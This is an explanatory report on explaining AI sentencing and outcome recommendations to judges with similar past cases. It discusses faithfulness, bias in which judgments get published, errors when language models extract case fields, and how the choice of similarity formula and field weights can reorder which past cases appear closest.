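# Explaining AI Legal Recommendations to Judges with Similar Past Cases

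## What the judge sees and what it is meant to explain

Decision-support systems for courts are programs that help a judge with a case but leave the decision to her. Many only sort files or search old judgments, but some propose an outcome, such as the length of a prison sentence or whether to grant an application. A judge who gets such a proposal will want to know what it is based on. One way to explain it is to show her similar past cases, with a measure of how similar each one is to the current case. This is called example-based explanation. Other kinds of explanation use rules or highlighted words.

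The case at hand is the undecided case. The recommendation is the outcome the system proposes for it, and the case collection is the set of stored past decisions that the system searches for similar cases. The judge makes the decision, and in Germany this is a constitutional matter. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence in court*, a 2026 news report, the federal justice ministry holds that a human must make the final decision in every dispute and answer for it personally.

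### An invented screen

Suppose a judge has to sentence a man for illegal possession of a weapon. She opens the system and finds a recommendation of 17 months, with three past cases below it.

| Past case | Overlap with the case at hand | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 18 months |
| B | 0.78 | 22 months |
| C | 0.51 | 8 months |

Overlap is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much two case descriptions share. Each description is made up of fields, which are recorded properties of a case, such as the type of weapon, each with a list of possible values. An overlap of 0.82 means that the two records agree on much of what somebody chose to record. It does not mean that the recommendation is 82 per cent likely to be right, or that a lawyer would find case A 82 per cent the same.

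Oddly, the two closest cases both ended in more than 17 months. Only case C, which is least like the case at hand, ended in less.

### Two questions about one number

The judge may ask why the system arrived at 17 months, and may also ask whether 17 months is legally right. If she asked a colleague why he would give 17 months, his answer would largely address both questions, because he would give reasons that he thinks are good in law. An explanation of how software arrived at 17 months may not show that 17 months is legally right, so the same three cases can help answer one question and be useless for the other.

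Suppose the system averages the three sentences, giving more weight to closer cases. Any accurate explanation of the 17-month figure must then include case C, because without it the average would be above 18. Case influence is how much the recommendation would change if one past case were missing. Suppose also that an appeal court set aside the sentence in case C a year later, and nobody updated the collection. Case C would still help explain why the system recommended 17 months, but it would give the judge no reason to impose that sentence on this defendant.

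The reverse can also happen. Suppose a statistical model produces the 17, and a separate search program then lists the three most similar cases from the collection under it. Case A may be a careful decision on nearly the same facts by the court directly above the judge's own, and she may be right to rely on it. But it does not explain where the 17 came from, because the search ran after the model had produced the number. (Case A may also have been among the cases the model learned from, and may have slightly influenced the number, but that is a separate fact and hard to establish.) The three cases are a post hoc explanation, meaning one that a separate procedure produces after the output.

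Both systems put the same screen in front of the judge, and nothing on it lets her work out which of them she has.

For the legal question, the judge needs to know a past decision's legal authority, meaning how strongly it binds or persuades a court, whatever the system computed. Neither overlap nor case influence measures that. Samek and Schmid draw nearly the same distinction in *Nachvollziehbare KI*, a 2025 German white paper on explaining AI to different audiences. They write that an explanation people are to act on should show why the path from input to output is legally and ethically defensible as well as technically correct. That is hard to show with a list of cases. For courts, it may also be wrong to expect it from the software, because the judge has the duty to give reasons for a judgment. In *Artificial Intelligence and law*, a 2024 white paper from the same German expert platform,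 Rostalski and Janal also keep that duty with judges by requiring that they remain able to reach and justify a judgment with and without AI assistance.

### Why nobody can simply look inside

If the system averages three sentences, the judge can ask for the formula. A learned model is harder to explain because its developers do not write down its rules. They let a program adjust a large set of numbers until the model's outputs fit past examples.

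The presidents of Germany's higher regional courts explain to judges in their *Grundlagenpapier 2026* why a neural network's results are hard to retrace (Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte, 2026). With an older rule-based program, a person can at least in theory follow the steps from the facts to the result, as in a decision tree. A neural network may learn to recognise pictures of cats reliably, yet someone who looks at every number inside it will not find out whether it identifies a cat by the tail, the shape of the ears or some mixture. A network trained on sentencing decisions would be no easier to read. Its numbers would somehow reflect that a loaded gun tends to mean a longer sentence, but no single number would stand for the loaded gun.

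Opacity comes in degrees, though. Samek and Schmid point out that regressions and decision trees, the usual examples of transparent models, become hard to interpret too once they include many variables. The court presidents also object to calling AI a black box without considering how it is used. In their example, a language model summarises a file about an assault near a park bench. The German word "Bank" can mean a bench or a financial institution. Nobody could find where in the model the word is resolved to mean a bench, but that need not make the judge's decision less transparent.

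This seems right for summaries, because the judge can check them against the file. It does not apply to a recommended sentence, because the file does not contain the correct number of months. A judge who doubts a recommendation of 17 months has only her own assessment and whatever explanation the system offers.

The explanation could take several forms. It could be a rule, such as "loaded weapon and a previous conviction: 15 to 20 months". It could highlight the words in the file that most affected the number. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a well-known method of this type, changes the input slightly, observes how the output changes and marks the features that made the difference. The explanation could also consist of cases, and Samek and Schmid list several types of example. A counterfactual is a changed version of the input that would have led to another output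 ("with an unloaded weapon: 11 months"). A prototype is a typical member of a group. An influential data point is a training example with a strong effect on the output. Similar past cases with overlap figures look much like any of these on the screen, so the judge has to guess which type is meant unless the designer specifies it.

### Faithful or only plausible

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what produced the system's output. Plausibility is the degree to which it seems reasonable to its reader, faithful or not. The invented screen shows how easily an explanation can seem plausible. Three weapons cases with sentences between 8 and 22 months would look as sensible under a recommendation of 15 or 19 months as under one of 17.

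Experts disagree about how faithful post hoc explanations can be. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) set out the sceptical side in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, an article on what people before the courts should learn about a judge's AI tools. One opaque model can yield several plausible explanations that contradict one another, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin therefore prefers the term "approximations" to "explanations", and wants courts to use models simple enough to read directly. The legal scholars Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen call post hoc explanations fool's gold. The German court presidents make much the same point more mildly, saying that methods such as LIME produce plausible reconstructions rather than an authentic record of the computation.

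However, Metikoš and van Domselaar also note that the methods differ in how faithful they are and that the field is changing. Samek and Schmid add that when a vendor keeps its model closed, the model can only be explained from the outside. They also think it is unrealistic to expect a complete explanation of a complex system, and note that people often fail to explain their own decisions completely.

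Similar cases can still be a faithful explanation of a recommendation if the system computes the recommendation from them and shows the judge every case that affected the result. If the recommendation comes from a model unconnected to the search for cases, the cases are only a plausible explanation. Looking at the screen won't show which kind of system it is, so finding out requires testing it.

### Why cases seem natural to lawyers

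Lawyers learn to argue from cases. They compare facts, argue over whether a difference matters, and ask why one defendant should get a longer sentence than another who did the same thing. A judge can also open a past judgment and read it. A highlighted word gives her a hint about the model, while case B gives her a whole set of facts, including circumstances for which the system has no field, and the court's reasons for choosing 22 months. She may find in those reasons that the man in case B had threatened a neighbour with the gun, and put the case aside. She is also used to looking for the counter-case, a similar past case decided the other way, because counsel for the losing side would bring it up.

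The legal weight of a past case depends on the judge's legal system. In common law countries such as England and the United States, a higher court's ruling on a point of law binds the courts below it, and a judge who does not want to follow it must show that her case differs in a relevant way. In civil law countries such as Germany and Italy, statute binds the judge, while past decisions are mostly just persuasive, more so when they come from a high court or form a settled line. (Some decisions do bind, such as the rulings of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court.) This difference matters less for the invented screen, because even in a common law court, only the rule of law that decided the earlier case is binding, and the 18 months in case A would rarely be such a rule. A judge in either tradition would read case A mainly as a sign of what other courts have found appropriate.

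Judges' familiarity with cases is a reason to use them as explanations, but it also makes it easier to confuse an explanation of the system's output with a justification of the sentence it recommends. In legal writing, an author cites a case under a conclusion as a reason for that conclusion. A judge who sees case A under "17 months" will probably read it the same way, even if the software showed it only because its record resembles the current one. Highlighted words carry less of this risk because nobody mistakes a coloured phrase for a legal authority.

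### What courts have so far

No court system described in the sources considered here gives its judges the invented screen. Several have parts of it.

ADELE (Analytics for Decisions of Legal Cases), a research tool for judges in Italy and Bulgaria, comes closest. Its developers presented a demonstration version at test events with judges in both countries after September 2022, and the final pilot followed in April 2023. According to the University of Bologna, the tool's functions include predicting outcomes, finding similar cases, extracting arguments and keywords, and analysing citations. Yet Metikoš and van Domselaar report that ADELE cannot explain how it reached a specific prediction. Users get a general description of the system, which may help a judge decide whether to use the tool at all. In the invented example, however, that description would be the same whether the number was 17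 or 27.

ADELE also appears to have stayed a pilot. In February 2026 its status was still "Pilot/Beta version" in the Greek Ministry of Justice's *ΕΦΑΡΜΟΓΕΣ ΤΝ ΣΤΑ ΔΙΚΑΣΤΙΚΑ ΣΥΣΤΗΜΑΤΑ* (2026), a list of court AI tools recorded by CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission for the efficiency of justice.

Also in Italy, the Court of Appeal of Brescia has a platform with labour and business law decisions from its own court and the ordinary court there. According to IRCAI's directory entry, *Predictive Justice (Giustizia Predittiva)*, users follow a guided path to the decisions most similar to their legal issue. The entry describes a search tool, although the platform is named for prediction and IRCAI lists it under outcome prediction.

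OLGA, in Germany, helps the Stuttgart Higher Regional Court sort appeals into categories, extracts data from the files and searches them. The court had received thousands of appeals from car buyers over manipulated diesel engines. A state government answer, published by the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, the state parliament, reports more than 3,000 appeals for each specialised panel and dates the start of the project to 2022. *KI basierte Massenverarbeitung in der Justiz* (Metz, 2024), a set of slides from the vendor IBM, describes the situation before OLGA: over 13,000 open appeals, four panels that handled nothing else, prepared orders for each category of case, and staff who sorted the appeals into those categories by hand. OLGA recommends no outcome, so there is little to explain. A judge who doubts an appeal's category can check the file.

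In a later answer to the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, the state government argues that errors are easier to trace in specialised systems than in general-purpose ones, and says OLGA showed that developers and users must work closely together. The government commissioned OLGA, and its argument concerns sorting. Metikoš and van Domselaar described OLGA as in use in December 2025. The 2026 heise online report covers comparable German projects, including Jano for anonymising judgments and Maki for mass proceedings. It does not mention OLGA, but this is only weak evidence about whether the tool is still in use.

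INACIA, a Brazilian system, explains individual outputs. It uses a large language model to sort cases by whether they have a basis in law, and the model is instructed to give reasons for each classification. Metikoš and van Domselaar present it as an example of a specific explanation, in contrast to ADELE's general one. But the model generates these reasons itself, and Samek and Schmid warn that a language model's account of how it reached a result is prone to the same errors as the rest of its output. INACIA's reasons can therefore be specific to the case without reflecting how the model actually classified it.

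The sentencing database that Rostalski and Janal propose looks most like the invented screen. A judge with a theft case would filter past judgments by the value of the stolen item, whether the defendant confessed, and previous convictions, then compare her intended sentence with what other courts imposed. She could then avoid a large deviation or justify it. The database would show her past judgments but no recommendation, so only the search's selection of cases would need explaining. If "17 months" appeared above the same list, the cases would also have to explain that number.

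### What the 2025 white paper offers a judge

Samek and Schmid organise their white paper around who needs an explanation, of what, for what purpose and in what form. They answer these questions with seven invented characters: a model architect, an AI researcher, a hospital doctor, a chemist, a product manager, an auditor and a consumer whose bank has refused him a loan. None is a judge. The doctor is probably the closest, as an expert in another field who has little knowledge of AI and little time, and who must be able to both act on a suggestion and challenge it. For the doctor, Samek and Schmid suggest interactive explanations built on examples, such as counterfactuals and prototypes. This is a proposal for a fictional person in medicine, not evidence about judges. They also note that people's perception of examples can be strongly subjective.

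It does mention courts in two places, giving justice and medical diagnosis as examples of fields where an explanation should help users trust a system neither too much nor too little, and where decision-makers need protection from a flood of information. A stricter term for the aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the recommendation when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. Similarly, the German court presidents want internal guidelines to require the person handling the case to check the result independently and discard the recommendation if in doubt. To do that, the judge needs information that can raise a doubt. On the invented screen, the fact that cases A and B both lie above 17 months could raise one in a way that "17 months" alone could not.

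The other passage is the closest thing to a specification for judges. Samek and Schmid take it from the full German version of the white paper by Rostalski and her colleagues. It requires that the people affected have open access to the factors a system used for its recommendation and to the weight of each. They must also be able to learn the judge's own reasons for following the recommendation or not.

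The invented screen would fail the first part of this test. It names three cases and gives each a number, but it does not show which fields went into the 0.82 or how much each counted. The defendant could not tell whether cases A and B ranked highest because of the weapon, his record or the town where the police stopped him.

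## Assembling and describing the past cases

Before software can show an overlap of 0.82 next to case A, someone has to decide which judgments go into the case collection and how to describe each one so that a program can compare them. The judge sees none of this work, so she can't tell from the three rows on her screen whether the record of case A gives the wrong type of weapon, or whether the cases most like hers are missing from the collection.

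### Which decisions go in

Published decisions are the easiest to collect, but in Germany they are a small minority. Arbeitskreis Informationsfreiheit's *Veröffentlichung von Gerichtsentscheidungen* (2026), a report by a working group of the country's freedom of information commissioners, uses a count by the broadcaster SWR's data team of judgments from 2023 and 2024 in the state court databases. The published share ranged from 1.5 per cent in Rhineland-Palatinate to 5.6 per cent in Bavaria. Bitkom's *Open Data in der Justiz* (2026), a position paper from the digital industry association, cites the same team's figures of about 3.5 per cent nationally and about 1.3 per cent for civil cases in the regional courts. Higher courts publish more, with 8.2 per cent in the higher regional courts and 67.3 per cent in the higher administrative courts.

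The SWR team did not look at criminal courts or local courts, so these figures do not show how many weapons sentences are public. Criminal judgments are also harder to get than civil ones. According to Arbeitskreis Informationsfreiheit, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2017 that giving outsiders anonymised copies of civil decisions is part of the courts' public task, but held in 2018 that outsiders must show a legitimate interest to get copies of criminal decisions.

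A large database can still contain only a small share of all judgments. North Rhine-Westphalia had 210,406 decisions online in February 2026 and adds 8,000 to 9,000 a year, but the state government (Landesregierung Nordrhein-Westfalen) does not know what percentage of judgments this represents. It told the state parliament this in *Erhöhung der Quote veröffentlichter Gerichtsurteile zur Nutzbarmachung für KI*, a report on publishing more judgments so that AI systems can use them.

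The missing decisions are not a random selection. Judges decide what merits publication, and many see no point in publishing a first-instance decision that applies settled law to ordinary facts. Staff time also limits publication, because checking the anonymisation of one judgment can take up to three hours. In some German states, most decisions are published because an outsider requested them, which favours better-known decisions since people can only request those they have heard of.

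Suppose a court sentences forty people in a year for keeping an unlicensed pistol at home. Thirty-six get 8 to 12 months, and their judgments go unpublished because they are routine. The other four get 18 to 24 months, and the court publishes those judgments because each raised a new legal point or made the news. A judge who searches the published decisions finds four cases that really are similar to hers and concludes that about 20 months is normal. She can't tell from the overlap figures that these sentences are unusually long, because the software computes the figures only for cases in the collection.

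Other cases end with nothing to publish because the claimant withdraws, the defendant accepts the claim, the parties settle, or the prosecution or the court discontinues the case. In a civil collection, the judge therefore sees mostly disputes that both sides thought worth fighting to the end. In a criminal collection, she doesn't see the mild weapons cases that ended without a conviction, so the offence looks more serious than it usually is.

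A court can avoid part of this by building a collection from its own files. In *Textual similarity for legal precedents discovery*, Mentzingen, António and colleagues (2024) worked with the proceedings of SUSEP, the Brazilian insurance regulator, which judges infractions by insurers and brokers much as an administrative court would. They point out that law reports usually cover only superior courts and add new judgments late, so a judge may have trouble finding what her own court decided last year. Internal files solve that problem, but they contain no judgments for cases that settled.

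Legal reforms affect how far back to collect cases, because a sentence from before a reform may mislead even if it correctly records past practice. Israel amended its criminal law in 2012 to make courts specify and justify a sentencing range, partly by reference to punishment in similar cases. Bragilovski, Erza and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Conceptual Modeling in Explainable AI*, collected weapons judgments only from 2018 onwards, after the amendment. In Harris County, Texas, a 2019 court settlement replaced a rigid bail schedule that had tied release to the ability to pay. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, used only cases from 2020 to 2025, although the public data go back to 2009.

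However, strict selection leaves fewer cases to compare. The Texas researchers began with 531,921 cases and had 22,361 left after removing records such as duplicates, cases without a bail hearing and incomplete entries. The Israeli collection has 137 cases and a list of 14 weapon types. If the cases were spread evenly, there would be about ten for each type, but they may not be, and a judge with a sniper rifle case might find none.

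### Fields, factors and embeddings

The designers must then choose how to describe each judgment. They can draw up fields with lawyers, as on the invented screen. A judge can check each field and its value against the judgment and object if they are wrong. But fields capture only what their designers thought of. Manchanda and colleagues describe two bail hearings for family assault, both recorded as the same class of misdemeanour. In one, a man had threatened a woman and slammed a car door on her ankle. In the other, a man had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their three-month-old child. The judge gave only the first defendant a personal bond, which means release without paying money up front. The judge's reason was the intensity of the violence, which had no field in the court data.

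A factor is a fact pattern that favours one side of a legal question. If the question is whether to suspend a prison sentence for a weapons offence, "handed the gun in himself" favours suspension and "carried it loaded in public" weighs against it. Factors belong to a tradition of modelling legal argument with cases, which *Explaining the Judges’ Decisions Criteria* (Santos, Campos and colleagues, 2025) traces to Kevin Ashley's work of 1990. Their advantage over plain fields is that each one has a direction, so a program can report both that two cases share a point and which side it favours. Factors do not record degree, so a man who handed in the gun the day he found it gets the same factor as one who did so after ten years. They also suit questions with two sides, such as "grant" or "refuse", better than a choice between sentences of 17 and 22 months.

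The third option, an embedding, needs no list. An embedding is a long row of numbers that a trained program computes from a text, so that texts with similar wording or content get similar numbers. It can reflect details that nobody would have created a field for, and it takes none of the lawyers' time. But its numbers are as unreadable as those inside a neural network, so a judge who doubts an overlap cannot find out which facts produced it.

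Embeddings may also pick up the wrong kind of similarity. Bragilovski and colleagues tried OpenAI models and fastText, an older embedding program, on their weapons judgments. Both responded more to shared wording than to legally important facts such as the weapon's condition or the purpose of having it. Embeddings can even match two judgments because they share the same judge's prose style.

Earlier tests on other courts gave mixed results. Mentzingen and colleagues describe a 2011 study of Indian Supreme Court judgments in which five experts rated 20 pairs of judgments. Comparing only legal terms, or counting the earlier judgments that both cited, matched the experts' ratings better than comparing all the words. In a larger Indian comparison from 2021, simple word counts did better than some neural embeddings. Mentzingen and colleagues also tried more than a hundred combinations and checked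 them against ratings from legal experts at SUSEP. The best ones used small pieces of text, especially extracted concepts and the relations between them. None of these tests used current models, which may do better.

### Turning 137 weapons judgments into records

Bragilovski and colleagues, at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, described cases using a schema, a list of fields and permitted values that they drew up with three district attorneys from the Ministry of Justice. These lawyers usually judged similarity by looking at a case as a whole, and found it hard to say what made two cases alike. Writing down what made cases similar seems to have been useful to them even before any software existed.

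The schema first sorts the sentences of a judgment into five categories: offence circumstances, confession, punishment, general circumstances and irrelevant. Under offence circumstances, it has fields such as the type of weapon, its status, the purpose of having it, what the defendant did with it, and how he obtained and kept it. Each field has a question for a language model and, where possible, a list of values in order of severity. For example, a dismantled weapon ranks below one that is separated from its ammunition, and a pistol ranks below a submachine gun.

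That order is a legal judgment, and a defence lawyer might have ranked some values differently or added fields, such as one for the defendant's fear of a violent neighbour. The district attorneys were presumably all prosecutors, judging by their job title. The researchers acknowledge that the attorneys' experience may have biased the schema, and recommend involving a more varied group of experts.

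The researchers then labelled 3,200 sentences from the 137 judgments by hand. The labellers mostly agreed, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.8. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) The researchers used these labels to train a program to pick out sentences about particular details, such as the weapon. The program worked better in two steps, first finding sentences about the offence and then sorting them into fields, although the advantage shrank with more training data. It did worst on categories with few examples.

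Next, a language model read each selected sentence and answered the question for its field. The researchers had also filled in the fields by hand to check the model's answers. They compared the two versions with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared values divided by the total number of values in both lists. If the hand-made record contains "on his body", "in the car" and "hidden", and the model finds only the first two, the score is 2 × 2 / (3 + 2) = 0.8. These scores measure the overlap between two records of the same case, not between different cases.

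| Field | Dicta 2.0 (Hebrew language model) | Claude 3.0 | C4AI | Fixed search patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon type | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Weapon status | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Purpose | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Use | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| How kept | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| How obtained | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.37 |

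The researchers regard a score above 0.6 as at least medium quality, and the best average was 0.70. But the best model overall scored only 0.40 for weapon status, slightly below a simple search for fixed word patterns. This is a serious weakness because few facts matter more to sentencing than weapon status, which records details such as whether the gun had a bullet in the barrel or was stored in pieces in a cupboard. Weapon status was also among the fields that most often led one of the study's later models to classify two cases as dissimilar. The models are several generations old, and newer ones may well extract facts from Hebrew judgments more accurately, but anyone who builds such a system would still need to check the scores field by field.

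In one of the study's own examples, the model wrongly extracted "submachine gun" from the sentence "The defendant was charged with trafficking in M16 weapons". An M16 is an assault rifle, and "assault rifle" was on the list of permitted answers.

Mistakes like this affect everything computed afterwards. If the sorting program misses the sentence about the M16, the language model is never asked about the weapon and the field may stay empty. If the program finds the sentence but the model answers wrongly, the severity order is applied to a weapon the defendant never had. To measure the effect, Bragilovski and colleagues ran the same comparison of cases on records of different quality. The comparison worked best with hand-made records, worse when a model extracted the values from sentences that people had sorted, and worse again when software did both steps. The fully automatic version still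 did better than fastText embeddings of the raw text.

On the invented screen, such an error would show the judge an overlap of 0.78 instead of 0.65. One remedy is to store each value with its source sentence, which the sorting step has already found. A judge who sees "M16" next to "submachine gun" can then spot the mistake without technical knowledge. The attorneys in the study said they could inspect the intermediate results and discuss problems in familiar legal terms, but they were not judges and had helped to build the schema.

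This test also differs from a working court because all 137 cases already had judgments. A new case has only a file, with an indictment, witness statements and perhaps a police report, and the parties may still dispute whether the gun was loaded. A program that does well on judgments may do worse on these documents, or record the prosecution's version as fact. Judgments are also selective, since a judge who has settled on a heavy sentence will tend to emphasize the facts that support it. Mentzingen and colleagues avoided the mismatch between judgments and case files by comparing old and new cases using the documents that opened each proceeding.

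### Whose practice the collection records

Even when every field in a collection is correct, the outcomes are the decisions of particular judges. Manchanda and colleagues studied how much this matters among 21 magistrates in Harris County who decide bail for people charged with misdemeanours. After hearing the prosecution and the defence, a magistrate either grants a personal bond or sets a secured bond, which requires money. The results may not apply to sentencing.

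For each magistrate, a program searched for all the small decision trees that matched their decisions about equally well. A decision tree is a short series of questions, such as whether the defendant is under 25 or has another case pending. In about 18 per cent of cases, none of the magistrate's trees gave the actual decision. The researchers read the documents for 100 of these cases and found an explanation for each. Some forms contained errors, such as ticks for both types of bond. In other cases, the magistrate knew about charges in another county or had heard details at the hearing that the data did not include.

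The researchers removed these cases and fitted one tree per magistrate to the rest. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a tree with at most five levels of questions matched at least 85 per cent of the remaining decisions. That is a high rate for such simple rules, but it is inflated because the removed cases were exactly the ones that good trees got wrong. For a magistrate with an average share of removed cases, 85 per cent of the remaining decisions is about 70 per cent of all decisions. Before the removal, the best tree for each magistrate matched between roughly 60 and 99 per cent of decisions.

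The magistrates' trees also differed in which variables mattered. Age mattered for all 21 magistrates and the number of earlier warrants for 19, but whether the defendant was African American ranked among the 15 most important variables for 12. When the researchers applied the trees of Judge 4 and Judge 9 to the same cases, the predictions differed in about 94 per cent of cases with a defendant aged 24 or younger.

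Manchanda and colleagues also compared the outcomes of pairs of similar cases. The outcomes agreed about 76 per cent of the time when the same magistrate had decided both cases, and about 55 per cent of the time when two different magistrates had. The researchers call the second figure close to random guessing, but that comparison is rough, since two magistrates who refuse most personal bonds would often agree by chance. Unrecorded details could explain some of the disagreement, but they should affect both kinds of pair. The gap therefore probably reflects differences between magistrates, unless some of them regularly got different kinds of cases.

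If a system pooled all these decisions, its recommendation for a young defendant could depend on whether Judge 4 or Judge 9 happened to decide the nearest past cases. Averaging the two judges' decisions would describe a practice that neither follows. Once the system was in use, decisions that followed its recommendations would also enter the pool as new cases.

Many collections have too few decisions per judge to reveal such differences. Santos and colleagues used a language model to extract the circumstances and the sentences imposed from 769 decisions made in 2022 by 290 judges in São Paulo, an average of fewer than three each. Final sentences for simple theft ranged from 4 to 60 months, with a median of 14. With so few decisions per judge, it is hard to tell how much of that range comes from differences between the thefts rather than between the judges.

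On the invented screen, one strict colleague of the judge could have decided both cases A and B. Their sentences of 18 and 22 months would then be weak evidence of what courts generally impose. Santos and colleagues replaced judges' names with codes before grouping the judges by sentencing pattern. A case collection could store similar codes, so that the software could show, without naming anyone, that the same person decided both cases.

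## Computing overlap and importance

Once every past case has a record, a program can compare each one with the record of the current case. Several formulas can do this, and they give different results for the same two records. A judge who sees 0.82 next to case A therefore can't interpret the figure without knowing which formula produced it.

### Formulas for overlap

Suppose one defendant's gun is listed as "in the car" and "hidden", and another's only as "in the car". The Dice coefficient, which the Israeli researchers also used to check extracted fields, doubles the number of shared values and divides by the total number of values in the two lists: 2 × 1 / (2 + 1) = 0.67. The Jaccard coefficient divides the number of shared values by the number of distinct values across the two lists: 1 / 2 = 0.50.

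Jaccard and Dice scores both run from 0 for nothing shared to 1 for identical lists. Dice is higher whenever the lists agree only in part, so a designer could raise many of the overlap scores on the screen just by switching from Jaccard to Dice. The two always rank pairs in the same order on a single field, but they can produce different closest past cases when a program averages several fields.

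Santosh, Elganayni and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating Precedents for Legal Judgement Prediction*, used Jaccard to compare the human rights convention articles that applicants invoked in cases at the European Court of Human Rights. If one applicant relies on Articles 3, 5 and 6 and another on Articles 5, 6 and 13, the overlap is 2 / 4 = 0.50. The researchers preferred this to counting citations because judges can't cite every relevant case and may cite one simply out of familiarity. They concede that the measure is coarse, since two cases under the same articles may have quite different facts.

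A program can combine several field scores into one overlap by taking their weighted mean. It multiplies each score by the field's weight, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the weights. If weapon type scores 1 with a weight of 3, and purpose scores 0 with a weight of 1, the overlap is (3 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 0.75. With equal weights it would be 0.50.

Embeddings contain no values to match, so they need another formula. Cosine similarity multiplies the numbers in matching positions, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of both rows, where the length of a row is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Simple word counts show how it can go wrong. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Vital is the Jurisprudential Relevance*, describe a Chinese case in which the police found drugs in a safe in the defendant's rented home. One past case involves guns in a safe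 in a rented home, and another involves drugs on an electric bicycle. Here is a much simplified version, with a 1 for each word that occurs:

| | police | home | safe | drugs | guns | Cosine with the case at hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case at hand | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| Guns in a safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 / (2 × 2) = 0.75 |
| Drugs on a bicycle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 / (2 × 1.41) = 0.71 |

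The gun case scores as more similar, even though a different article of the criminal code applies to it. In the original example, experts labelled it a mismatch, but Xu and colleagues report that existing language models still gave it a relatively high similarity.

### Two pairs of weapons cases

Bragilovski and colleagues print the field scores for two pairs of their weapons judgments. They labelled one pair highly similar and the other not similar.

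| Field | Similar pair | Score | Dissimilar pair | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon type | pistol / pistol | 1.00 | improvised submachine gun / pistol | 0.24 |
| Weapon status | OK / separated from ammunition | 0.00 | bullet in the barrel / separated from ammunition | 0.62 |
| Purpose | self-defence / self-defence | 1.00 | conflict / self-defence | 0.40 |
| Use | no / no | 1.00 | shooting / blank | 0.00 |
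| How kept | in the car, hidden / in the car | 0.90 | on his body, in the car / at home, in the car | 0.81 |
| How obtained | blank / blank | 1.00 | blank / blank | 1.00 |
| Plain average (not in the study) | | 0.82 | | 0.51 |

The study does not give a single figure for each pair. This report calculates the averages in the last row, and the variations on them below, from the study's printed scores.

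In both pairs, neither record includes how the defendant obtained the gun. The program counted this as a perfect match, although a detail missing from both judgments is not something they have in common. Without that field, the averages fall to 0.78 and 0.41. In the dissimilar pair, the "use" field is blank in only one record, which the program counted as a complete mismatch. Removing that field as well raises the pair's average to 0.52. The treatment of blanks alone can therefore change this pair's average by 0.11, and the invented screen would not show the judge how the program handled them.

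Field weights can have a larger effect. Suppose a designer thinks weapon status matters most and gives it a weight of 0.5 and each of the other five fields 0.1. The similar pair then scores 0.49 and the dissimilar pair 0.56, so the order reverses. A man who fired a submachine gun in a conflict now ranks as the closer match, although the records and field scores are unchanged.

That reversal depends on an odd score for weapon status. Compared with a gun stored apart from its ammunition, a gun with a bullet in the barrel scored 0.62 and an ordinary working gun scored 0.00, although the working gun seems more similar. The study describes Dice as a comparison of sets of values, so "improvised submachine gun" and "pistol" should also score 0 because they are different values. It does not explain where the partial scores come from.

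The partial scores fit a comparison of spelling. "Pistol" has 6 different characters and "Improvised Submachine Gun" has 19, if capitals and the space count separately. The two share i, s and o, and 2 × 3 / (6 + 19) = 0.24. The same method gives 0.62 for the bullet in the barrel and reproduces the other partial scores, allowing for some variation in capital letters. This is a reconstruction from the printed numbers, and the researchers do not say that they compared characters. But this mistake can easily happen when software is given a piece of text instead of a list of values.

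With whole values, the averages would be 0.78 and 0.25. The weights that reversed the order would then give 0.47 and 0.15, keeping the similar pair well ahead. A judge who sees only the final overlap cannot notice such a problem, but one who sees the table of field scores can question why a loaded gun and an unloaded one are rated 62 per cent alike.

A program could also give partial credit on purpose, using the severity order in the study's schema. Suppose there were five grades: dismantled, separated from ammunition, functional, loaded, and with a bullet in the barrel. The program could divide the number of steps between two grades by the largest possible number, four, and subtract the result from 1. "Separated" and "functional" are one step apart, so they would score 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, while "separated" and "bullet in the barrel" are three steps apart and would score 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. This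 method assumes that all steps are equally large. A lawyer may dispute that assumption, but she could see it in the formula.

### Learning which pairs are similar

Bragilovski and colleagues had a program learn from examples which combinations of scores make two cases similar, instead of averaging the scores. The examples were 156 of the 9,316 possible pairs of their 137 cases, each rated from 1 to 5. Pairs rated 3 ("somewhat similar") or higher counted as similar. The researchers appear to have rated the pairs themselves, although they refer to expert judgment in the abstract. They do not mention any judges taking part.

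The program was a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. It received the field scores for each pair, and the researchers tested it on pairs not used in its training. Its precision was 0.70, so 70 per cent of the pairs it called similar were labelled similar. Its recall was 0.57, so it missed 43 per cent of the pairs labelled similar. The researchers chose the cut-off for "similar" that gave the best performance, apparently on these same test pairs, so the forest may do somewhat worse on new ones.

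They also gave the language model Claude the two records and asked whether the cases were similar, without training it on the rated pairs. Its precision and recall were both 0.68. Claude found more of the similar pairs than the forest did, perhaps partly because it compared the values themselves, while the forest's scores may partly reflect spelling. Claude answered only yes or no, with a written explanation, so there is no similarity score, such as 0.82, to show on the screen.

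In the printed example, Claude called two cases similar because both defendants had fired a gun in a conflict and carried it on the body. It treated the difference between a pistol and an improvised submachine gun as a nuance. By contrast, the researchers analysed the forest with SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among its inputs, and found that weapon type, weapon status and how the defendant kept the weapon contributed most to its predictions that a pair was dissimilar. A language model has no fixed field weights to inspect, and it may treat the same difference as decisive in the next pair.

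The forest learned from records people had filled in by hand. In automatic use, its input for weapon status would often be wrong because the language models extracted that field poorly.

### Can lawyers put numbers on facts?

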